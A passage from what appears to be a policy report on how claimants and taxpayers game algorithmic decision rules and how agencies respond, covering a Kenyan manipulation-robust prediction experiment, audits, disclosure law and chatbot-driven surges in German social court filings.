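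A stable point can still be bad. At $200, the agency's model predicts exactly what people report, but people report twice what they spend. The agency would discover this by checking receipts for a random sample of claims, but not by collecting more claims data.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a case in which retraining never settles. Their rule uses three features, and the most informative one is also the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression gives that feature a large weight, people fake it, and the next regression shifts the weight to the other features. People then have no reason to fake the most informative feature, so it looks reliable again in the following round.

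| Rule | Average squared error on training data | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| First regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Rule fitted to the expected response | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The rule was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. An official who looked only at the middle column would have approved every retrained version and rejected the one that worked. The researchers chose numbers that made gaming very damaging, so the size of the errors means little.

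Retraining a model more often can make manipulation worse, even though it gives people less time to exploit each version. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) found this in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, which models lenders and loan applicants over many rounds. They used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Each lender sets a low, medium or high threshold. Qualified applicants either apply as they are or pay to strengthen their position. Unqualified applicants either fake their figures cheaply or spend more to actually improve their finances.

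Lenders in the model tended to become strict, which made qualified applicants spend too much. Faster retraining could end with most unqualified applicants gaming the system. A plausible reason is that lenders who retrain quickly relax their thresholds as soon as faking declines, before applicants have had time to benefit from honest improvement. This result comes from a mathematical model of competing lenders, and a national benefits agency has no competitors. It is therefore a reason for an agency to test its retraining schedule rather than slow it down.

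Couto and colleagues also found that it helped to detect fakes better and to tell rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, refused to tell parents what was missing from their files.

### Measuring what people can fake

An agency can anticipate gaming only if it knows how hard each feature is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya and then ran what they believe is the first field test of a learned rule that accounts for gaming. Many Kenyan lenders use data on how applicants use their phones to decide on small loans, and at the time 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that paid people based on a prediction about them.

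The experiment involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and the apps they opened. In control weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as three shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Some offers deducted money for each action instead. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour showed how strongly people responded to the money.

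The researchers assumed that each further step away from a person's natural behaviour costs more than the one before. If changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½cd², and the rule pays w for each unit, the person gains wd − ½cd². This is largest when d = w/c, so doubling the payment doubles the change and doubling the cost halves it. With many behaviours, the formula becomes

x* = x + C⁻¹w

where x is the person's natural behaviour, w is the list of weights in the rule, and C is a matrix of costs. The entries off the diagonal of C allow for behaviours that people change together, for example when sending more texts brings in more replies. The Kenyan data were too noisy to estimate these, so the researchers set them to zero.

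Sending texts was the easiest behaviour to fake. The estimated effect of paying a typical person one cent per action was about 29 more texts sent a week, but only two more calls made and less than one more received. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to shift. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

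The responses roughly fitted the formula. Behaviour changed about in proportion to the payment, although people responded less to deductions than to rewards.

### Fitting the rule to the expected response

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict the target from natural behaviour. The robust version chooses the constant a and the weights w that minimise the average of

(y − a − w · (x + C⁻¹w))²

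where y is the payment the person should get. The weights appear twice because they determine both the payment and how people change their behaviour to increase it.

Manipulation does damage when people change their figures by different amounts, because a high figure could then mean either real need or skill at faking. If everyone changed theirs by the same amount, the agency could subtract that amount from the constant.

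Suppose an agency wants to pay each claimant their true costs, which vary around the average with a standard deviation of $100. Half of claimants always report truthfully. The other half add $200 to their figure if the agency pays the full reported amount, and proportionately less if it pays only a share. The agency knows this and adjusts the constant in its payment formula to offset the average overstatement, but it can't tell which claimants overstate their costs.

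| Weight on reported costs | Added by those who fake | Typical error in payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $100 |
| 0.59 | $118 | $54 |
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | $0 | $100 |

Trusting the reports fully and ignoring them do equally badly. Giving them a weight of 0.59 nearly halves the error, because it keeps much of their information while weakening the reason to inflate them. The formula treats overpaying by a dollar as just as bad as underpaying by a dollar, so an agency more worried about underpaying poor families would need to change it.

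The Kenyan rule for predicting income changed in the same way:

| Behaviour | Cost of faking | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The weights are in cents per action, and the costs are the values of c in the formula. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so both rules pay for calls and deduct for texts. Under the standard rule, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer. The robust rule's weight on texts sent would lead them to send about three fewer. The robust rule still relies on calls, which are harder to fake.

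### What happened when people could see the rule

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Other versions rewarded looking intelligent, married or good with technology. The experiment randomised whether a standard or a robust rule set the payment, and whether participants saw only the goal or the full formula, with a calculator that showed what each change would earn.

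People who saw only the goal were bad at guessing what the rule rewarded. Across all the rules, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went the wrong way. Among people who saw the formula, 75 percent of the changes went the right way.

The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what people received and what they should have received, averaged over all the traits:

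| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a visible robust rule raised the error by only 9.3 percent. The second comparison is the most useful for an agency deciding whether to publish, although it combines the effects of changing the rule and disclosing it. If the agency already used the robust rule, showing it would raise the error by 11 percent. The figures were 17 and 6 percent in an earlier version of the study, the July 2023 draft of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), which the newer paper replaces.

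When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02). For the income rule alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance. In the control weeks, when nobody gamed the rules, the robust rule's error would have been only about 2 percent higher than the standard rule's.

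The effect of disclosure on accuracy is less certain. In the August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report results for people whom the app had never paid, during training, to change the behaviours in the rule they later faced. When people could see the rules, the robust rule still had a lower error than the standard one, $4.11 against $4.68. But in this group both rules did better when shown than when hidden. The standard rule's error when hidden was $5.12, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The robust rule's advantage therefore holds in this group, but the 23 percent penalty for disclosing the standard rule does not.

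The experiment probably also overstates how much a typical rule would suffer. The researchers chose these traits partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare, which favours rules that are easy to game. But the rules were poor predictors to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. An agency with tax records would start with much better predictions and might have more accuracy to lose.

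The model of behaviour was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rules when people could see them, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was close. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by keeping weight off features that are easy to manipulate, and may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs.

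That matters because few agencies could run such an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. One respondent expected people to fake calls: "call a friend and we put our phones down". Respondents mostly thought faking was easier than it was, and the correlation between their guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. But in simulations where the rules were disclosed, a robust rule for predicting income built from the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a robust rule built from the measured costs. Using the guesses did not improve predictions of intelligence.

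The researchers also used the Kenyan measurements to simulate repeated retraining. After about four rounds, the ordinary rules did almost as well as the robust ones, but then they got worse. The income rule became slightly less accurate, and the intelligence rule ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining. Ordinary retraining can also undo a robust rule, because it treats observed behaviour as fixed. If the robust weights discourage people from faking a feature, the feature looks reliable in the new data, and the retrained model puts more weight on it. An agency that adopts a robust rule would have to account for people's expected response each time it refits the rule.

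### Dropping features that are easy to fake

Officials often deal with gaming by removing whatever claimants can manipulate. The US government does this in Medicare Advantage, which pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for sicker patients. Insurers report more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise their payments, and this was projected to cost $40 billion in 2025. In 2024 the government removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the payment formula. It also gave diabetes the same weight with and without complications, so that recording complications brings no extra money.

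Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, show that dropping features based only on how easy they are to fake usually gives a worse rule than necessary. An easily faked feature may be worth keeping if it predicts well and the remaining features are about as easy to fake. If the government drops one diagnosis from a formula, the retrained formula puts more weight on related diagnoses, and insurers can inflate those instead. Dropping a feature helps most when a harder-to-fake substitute carries much the same information.

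They also study ridge regularisation, a standard method that shrinks weights by penalising large ones. The best set of features with shrinkage can differ from the best set without it, so an agency should choose the features and the shrinkage together. Similarly, in the Kenyan simulations, excluding the most manipulable behaviours made rules harder to game but also discarded useful information, and in some cases the predictions got worse.

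Kaur and colleagues' main mathematical model simplifies gaming by assuming that all insurers have the same costs. Under a given formula, they therefore all inflate their reports by the same amount. The government could cancel the effect by cutting every payment by a fixed sum, and the interesting choices arise because the usual fitting methods don't make that correction. Kaur and colleagues report that dropping and shrinking features also help when costs differ or are uncertain, which is more realistic. Their case study simulated upcoding based on documented patterns in Medicare Advantage and did not test a change in the actual formula.

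The choice of features also matters for eligibility rules such as the poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia. Niehaus and others (2013), cited by Kaur and colleagues, found that extra criteria can make a rule more accurate in theory but harder to enforce. Each new question adds another answer that an interviewer has to check and that a corrupt interviewer could falsify.

### Comparing preparers and insurers

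A rule that works well on average can still pay out too much to the few organisations that game it hardest. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to find these organisations when an agency doesn't know their costs or motives. They treat the search as a causal problem, estimating how the same clients' claims would differ if another organisation had submitted them.

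Suppose two tax preparers each file 1,000 returns, and the agency wants to know which one inflates travel expenses more:

| | Preparer A | Preparer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rural clients | 800, of whom 50% claim travel | 200, of whom 60% claim travel |
| Urban clients | 200, of whom 10% claim travel | 800, of whom 20% claim travel |
| All clients | 42% claim travel | 28% claim travel |

Preparer A looks worse overall, but only because a larger share of A's clients are rural. B is ten percentage points more likely to claim travel for both rural and urban clients. If each preparer's clients were half rural and half urban, A would claim travel for 30 percent of them and B for 40 percent.

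Chang and colleagues proved that this kind of comparison can rank organisations by how strongly they game, but can't measure exactly how much each one does. If every preparer inflates travel costs, the ranking still puts one of them last. The comparison also depends on complete information about clients. If B's clients have longer commutes that nobody recorded, B will appear to inflate travel costs. The ranking is therefore a sensible way to choose whom to audit but a poor basis for penalties.

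An agency also has to know who prepared each claim, which the US government knew for its disaster loans but not for the Paycheck Protection Program.

### Known costs, repeated claims and invented claimants

The researchers in Kenya could measure how hard it was to fake behavior because they paid people to do harmless things like sending texts. A tax office can't offer random rewards for false expenses. It could instead vary the questions on its forms at random, as the Indonesian census experiment did, and compare the answers with outside records.

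The effort needed to manipulate a claim can also change, because a filing guide can spare its buyers weeks of trial and error. Each further step doesn't always take more effort than the last, although the Kenyan formula assumes it does. Applicants to the American relief grant could type "10" employees as easily as "2". When the effort is close to zero, the formula gives an enormous response to any weight. No choice of weights would have made the headcount reliable, so the agency needed to check it against something else.

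Most of these models also allow claimants only one response. Kenyan participants had about a week with each rule, and the researchers never gave anyone the hidden version of a challenge after showing them its formula, so the results for hidden rules describe people who were new to them. Someone with months to experiment would do better, just as the bidders in Tsuchiura seem to have learned to avoid a screen for near-identical bids.

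Imposters are the hardest problem for this approach. Strategic classification assumes a real person with true features, who finds a claim harder to make the further it is from the truth. An imposter has no true score to move away from, because they invent or borrow a claimant and give that claimant whatever features the rule rewards.

In the benefit example, an imposter who buys a stolen identity for $70 makes $430 on each successful claim, whether the threshold is 60 or 65, because reporting a higher score on an invented claim costs nothing extra. Raising the threshold takes money from entitled people without affecting the imposter. Failed claims don't deter imposters much either, because an imposter breaks even if the agency pays one claim in seven.

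Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying which loans a lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate different sets of phone data, and then took $30,000 in one day. The Kenyan experiment could not have captured this, because participants enrolled and installed the app in person at a research centre.

Defending against imposters depends on the cost of an additional identity. If checks raised the price of a usable identity from $70 to $300, an imposter would need to succeed with 60 percent of claims to break even. Features can also help if they come from records that a new identity lacks, such as several years of employer-reported wages. They help less against a thief who has also stolen a real worker's wage history.

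## Secrecy, disclosure and checks that are hard to game

Many agencies respond to gaming by keeping their decision rules secret. The IRS scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Inventory Function to help it choose which ones to audit. It does not tell taxpayers the formula or their own scores, and judges have accepted its reasoning that people who knew their scores could work out how to lower them. American freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if publishing them could help people get around the law.

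The case for secrecy is clearest for audits. If taxpayers learn that a tax office checks only refunds above $5,000, anyone tempted to cheat can claim $4,900 without being checked. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued more generally that if people know the tax office audits only certain groups, people outside them will cheat more.

### When disclosure leads to gaming

In 2019 two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, replied that knowing a rule is rarely enough to exploit it. They argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

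1. The rule relies on features that are only loosely tied to what the agency wants to know.
2. The disclosed information concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing those features, separately and together, is worth the cost.
4. The change gets a better decision without making the person more entitled to it.

Publishing an age criterion does no harm because claimants can't change their age. If a published rule rewards work and someone takes a job because of it, the agency is still rewarding the kind of person it wanted to reward.

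An agency can also disclose part of its model, publishing what it predicts, where the data come from and which features it uses, but withholding the weights. Canadian banks are open about the factors in their mortgage decisions, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign of gaming. People who know the features but not the weights have to guess which changes will help. Most of the Kenyan participants who saw only the goal of a rule guessed wrong.

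Cofone and Strandburg's argument that false answers are a minor threat fits mortgages better than benefits. It rests partly on the point that a question on a form already shows that the answer matters. That was true of the American relief grant, where everyone knew that a larger headcount brought more money. Their other reason is that agencies can usually get the information from someone else, but the pandemic programmes relied largely on what applicants typed. Imposters can also alter their claims easily, since changing 20 features of an invented claim takes no more effort than changing one. Hiding the weights given to those features slows imposters down, but anyone who can file many claims can estimate them.

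*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes several countermoves besides secrecy. An agency can collect more data, make its model more complex, change it often, or rely on features that are hard to alter. Each countermove affects some people more than others. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better at gaming, although poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive, and some people refuse to game on principle. They also say that people tend to call gaming cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the rich do it. Secrecy probably widens the gap, because clients of an experienced tax preparer benefit from what the preparer has learned from hundreds of earlier decisions, and people filing alone do not.

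### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Secrecy can also reduce the accuracy of a rule that the agency designed with gaming in mind. In the earlier example of a $500 benefit for people with need scores of 60 or more, the agency sets the threshold at 65 because it expects claimants to add up to five points. If the threshold is public, everyone entitled can reach it. If the agency hides it and claimants believe it is 64, people with scores from 60 to 63 raise their reports to 64, and people at 64 change nothing. The agency then refuses all of them, although they are entitled to the benefit and misjudged the threshold by only one point.

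Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the effect the price of opacity. It is the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real one. They proved that everyone whose result differs between the two cases would be approved under the published rule and refused under the secret one. Some of these people don't deserve approval, so the price can be negative. For example, if the agency had left the threshold at 60 and claimants had believed it was 58, people trying to cheat would have stopped short of 60, and entitled people would have passed by reporting truthfully.

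Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American lending website. They simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's applications and results. When applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples, the reduction was still about four points. With very few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied a loan they would have received under a published rule. This put applicants with few connections on the site at a particular disadvantage, because they had fewer examples to learn from.

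These applicants were simulated, and the lender had raised its standard on the assumption that they would respond accurately. In Kenya, where real people responded, disclosing a robust rule made it somewhat less accurate overall. Together, the two results suggest that an agency shouldn't raise a threshold to allow for gaming and then hide it, because doing so hurts the people who were supposed to clear the higher threshold.

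### Secrecy that protects the agency

Officials may also want secrecy for their own benefit. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, who can't easily check the work. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies this idea to decision systems, with the public as the principal and whoever designs or runs the system as its agent. Designers may choose cheap, inaccurate features, or focus on avoiding the errors they will be blamed for. A police department complains if its crime-prediction software misses a crime, but the people the software wrongly flags have no say in whether the department keeps it. Secrecy then hides the poor design, and the danger of gaming is a convenient excuse for it because weak features really are easy to game.

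Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates. An agency can publish how often it wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people in different groups without revealing how to get approved. If the errors fall mainly on one group, or are mostly of one kind, the agency should have to justify its design or disclose more. Where claimants could exploit the details, the agency can give that information to an oversight body instead of publishing it.

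Outsiders have already uncovered a racial disparity in IRS audits while the agency's formula stayed secret, and their findings don't help anyone avoid an audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and places of residence. They found that focusing on wrongly claimed refundable credits, instead of total unpaid tax, tended to increase the gap.

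Cofone and Strandburg presume that an agency can safely disclose a very accurate rule, because such a rule usually depends on something that is hard to fake. Their example is a charity that wants committed staff. Volunteering ten hours a week for five years is a reliable sign of commitment and hard to fake, while a single ten-hour stint is neither. One exception is a gang's secret meeting place, which identifies its members only until they learn that the police know about it.

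They consider gaming unimportant for very inaccurate rules because those rules already make so many mistakes. That reasoning doesn't hold for fraud detection. A model whose flags are mostly wrong can still do much better than random selection, and publishing its weights could destroy that advantage.

### What European law requires

A Dutch court considered the gaming argument in a case about System Risk Indication, or SyRI. This system let public bodies combine data, such as work, tax, debt and benefit records, about people in selected areas to pick out addresses for fraud investigations. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

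The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in detecting fraud and could use new technology to do it. But nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law did not require anyone to tell people individually that the system had processed their data. The court did not order the government to publish the whole model. The government did not appeal.

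The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an agency whose staff nearly always follow a risk score is probably making automated decisions.

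A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the same court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person should see.

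That kind of explanation also helps someone probing a system. Telling a refused claimant that €200 less income would have changed the decision reveals one point on the line between acceptance and refusal. Someone with 100 stolen identities could collect 100 such points. An agency can reduce this risk by confirming a claimant's identity before explaining a decision. The regulation also lets countries restrict these rights by law where necessary and proportionate for purposes such as taxation and social security.

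The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers how these systems are designed. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Agencies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, monitor it and tell people that it is being used on them. People affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision. The list of high-risk uses generally leaves out models that select tax returns for audit, although these models can cause the same kind of harm.

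The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for benefit systems. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the delay applies to both providers and the organisations that use the systems, and gives the EU time to publish technical standards. For systems already in use by public authorities, the original Act allowed until August 2030.

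### Information from third parties

Some checks work even when everyone knows about them. In Denmark, employers, banks and others report most personal income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers know it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment there with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the rest.

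Auditors found that people did not declare about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, compared with about 42 percent of the income that no third party reported. Because third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, people evaded tax on about 2 percent of the total.

The kind of income people had predicted evasion much better than their social characteristics did, which makes it less likely that people with a lot of self-reported income were simply less honest to begin with. The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. The audits could not uncover all evasion, especially of tax on cash wages, so the true rates were probably higher.

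Third-party data mainly stop opportunists from leaving out part of a salary, and they also correct honest mistakes. They do little about cash earnings, invented business costs or an undeclared partner, and they fail against an employer who files false reports or an imposter who has a real worker's wage records. Employers and banks do most of the extra work. Honest claimants benefit if the agency uses the data to fill in their forms, but they can suffer badly if it treats a mismatch as proof, as Britain did with flight records.

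### Random audits

A claimant can't avoid a random audit by changing the claim, so an agency can publish its whole method of selection. Whether the audits deter people depends on how many there are and how large the penalty is. Suppose a taxpayer evades $2,000 of tax. The tax office audits a share *p* of returns, always finds the missing tax, and charges a penalty of *f* times the tax on top of repayment. The taxpayer's expected gain is

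2,000 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p × f = 2,000 × [1 − p(1 + f)]

Someone who cares only about expected money therefore loses by cheating if p(1 + f) is greater than 1. This simple version of a theory that the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972 implies very high audit rates:

| Penalty on top of repayment | Cheating loses money if the audit rate is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
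| 75% | 57% |
| 400% | 20% |

With an audit rate of 1 percent, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the tax to make cheating unprofitable on average. No tax office audits at the rates in the table, yet most people pay. One reason is that the chance of detection is close to 100 percent for a salary reported by an employer. Another is that many people wouldn't cheat even if they would gain from it.

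Raising penalties costs the state less than doing more audits, but it makes each mistaken finding more harmful. Michigan's computer system imposed the 400 percent penalty in the table on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Penalties don't deter imposters, because the state can rarely find them. An audit of an imposter's claim helps only if it happens before payment.

Random audits are more useful for measuring fraud. If auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find 20 fraudulent ones, the estimated rate is 2 percent. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. The same 1,000 checks would give about the same precision in a programme with 50 million claims as in one with 100,000. Narrowing the margin to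 0.1 points would take about 75,000 checks.

Agencies need such samples to publish the error rates that Cofone and Strandburg ask for.

An agency doesn't have to choose between purely random and purely targeted audits. Suppose a model gives high scores to 10,000 of 100,000 claims, and the agency can afford 1,000 audits. It picks 800 at random from the high scores and 200 from the rest:

| | Claims | Audits | Wrong claims found | Estimated wrong claims in group |
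|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10,000 | 800 | 160 | 2,000 |
| Other scores | 90,000 | 200 | 2 | 900 |

The audits catch 162 wrong claims, compared with about 29 for a random sample, and the agency can still estimate that 2.9 percent of all claims are wrong. But the estimate for lower-scoring claims rests on only two cases, so the number of wrong claims in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 3,200. The agency might want to move some audits there. Australia's sampling by score band follows similar logic.

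Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied this trade-off with IRS data. Their method selects returns for audit at random, with higher probabilities for returns with larger predicted errors. Because the probabilities are known, the researchers can weight the audit results to estimate unpaid tax across all taxpayers. The method found about as much unpaid tax as approaches that aimed mainly to find it. The researchers tested it on past audits, so they couldn't observe whether taxpayers would behave differently under it.

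Adding some random audits also means that the $4,900 refund is no longer safe from checks. Random audits catch careful opportunists who have learned to score low, unless their false claims also satisfy the auditor. Most of the burden falls on honest people, who made 980 of the 1,000 claims in the sample. An agency can lighten the burden by continuing to pay them during the check and asking only for documents it can't get elsewhere. It can also tell them truthfully that it chose them at random, which doesn't help anyone game the system.

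### A message instead of a refusal

An agency can also use a risk score to decide who gets a reminder or a warning. Hauser, Greene and DeCelles (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, tested messages with an unemployment agency in an American state over three weeks in 2016. Claimants had to say online each week whether they had worked, because earnings reduce the benefit. Some of those who reported no earnings then saw a pop-up message. It might say that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in their county reported earnings accurately, that the agency verified earnings, or that fraud carried penalties.

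A machine learning model scored each claim from 1 to 100 for the risk of unreported earnings. The agency assigned claimants to the message group or the control group at random rather than by score, so the researchers could compare people with similar scores.

Across all 9,833 claimants, the messages made no statistically significant difference. Among submissions with scores of 80 or more, 7.07 percent in the message group declared earnings, compared with 3.52 percent in the control group. The messages had no clear effect in the four lower score bands. In an exploratory comparison among high-risk claimants, messages about other people's honesty, harm to others, verification and penalties had a reliable effect, but a plain reminder did not.

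The sums were modest. Claimants with the highest scores saw a message 5,440 times in total and declared about $23,000 more than they otherwise would have, or roughly $4 per message. Hauser and colleagues estimate that this could reach $400,000 a year, but people may start to ignore a message they see every week. There were too few audits to check whether the extra declarations were accurate, so some nervous claimants may have declared earnings they didn't need to.

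A claimant wrongly flagged by such a system loses a few seconds but keeps the rent money. A message is therefore a suitable response to a score that is often wrong, provided that it doesn't accuse anyone. It works on people who are tempted to leave out a week's casual work or who misunderstood the question. It doesn't stop an imposter, who can close the pop-up.

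## Language models used by claimants and by agencies

A complicated claim used to take hours to write, and the effort put off many people who were entitled to the money. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can draft an application, an appeal or a bid in minutes. Some people who would never have written to an agency now do, and others send much longer documents than they would have before. Anyone can also paste in the published criteria and ask for a text that meets all of them.

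Claimants often use chatbots to make legitimate claims. A disabled man who needs a chatbot to describe his condition clearly is still entitled to his benefit. But the same chatbot will write an equally clear account of a condition the claimant doesn't have, and an agency that reads only the text can't tell the true account from the false one.

### Surges in 84 government services

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the term covers someone who copies a chatbot's text into a form by hand. Requests have increased before when they became easier to make. The paper cites an app for reporting problems to the city of Boston, which raised the number of reports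 by 33 percent, though there were presumably no more problems to report.

The dataset contains 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. A language model searched the web for 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries and listed 2,288 services that might be affected. To be included, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier and evidence that demand had changed accordingly. The agency or a reputable outside source also had to attribute the change to the public's use of AI. Schmitz checked the cases by hand. Fewer than one service in twenty qualified, mostly because nobody had publicly attributed the change to AI.

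These conditions make each case more believable, but they rule out conclusions about cause. The dataset includes only services that had a surge and somebody who blames AI for it, so there is no comparison group. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume was rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI played no part, officials in many countries would all have to be making the same mistake. This is reasonable, but officials read the same news, and an overloaded agency may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing.

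In 87 percent of the cases, people used a model to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. There was no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, but the method would probably miss them. A short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, whereas a judge immediately recognises a 300-page brief written by a chatbot.

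Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the cases. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 and added obstacles in 14. In Japan, for example, the authorities blocked comments on an energy plan from certain internet addresses. Obstacles work quickly but deter poorer and less confident people first. Schmitz and colleagues prefer that agencies link services to a digital identity, so they can limit how many requests each person makes. They expect the worst surges where a successful request is worth a lot of money and difficult paperwork has kept the number of requests down, as with tax returns and court claims.

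### Germany's social courts

German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, charge claimants no court fees and don't require a lawyer. People who can't wait for a full hearing can ask for an urgent ruling. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI.

The 55 percent figure is the rise in urgent cases in only one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release by an association of judges. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports a similar rise at one court in that state, where urgent applications rose 53.2 percent and all filings rose 13.4 percent. Nationally, urgent cases rose 47 percent and ordinary lawsuits 10 percent, according to a survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte*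 (2026). The courts keep no statistics on how many briefs were written by chatbots.

Figures for the state of Hesse, from Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of its higher social court, put the rise in context:

| New cases in Hesse's social courts | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Basic income support for jobseekers | 6,793 | 3,461 | 4,927 |

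The courts had more cases in 2016, before claimants had chatbots to write them, than in 2025. But the recent rise is steep and continued into the first quarter of 2026, when filings were 46 percent higher than a year earlier. The report also attributes the rise to the cost of living and expects benefit reforms to bring more cases. One such reform took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to explain a rise that began in 2025.

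AI's effect on the work per case is easier to see. Judges in Hesse describe long briefs that misstate facts and cite rulings incorrectly. When a court asks a question, some claimants send another long brief instead of an answer, because they trust the chatbot more than the judge. Even so, Hesse's courts dealt with urgent cases in 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5 in 2024, though ordinary lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20.

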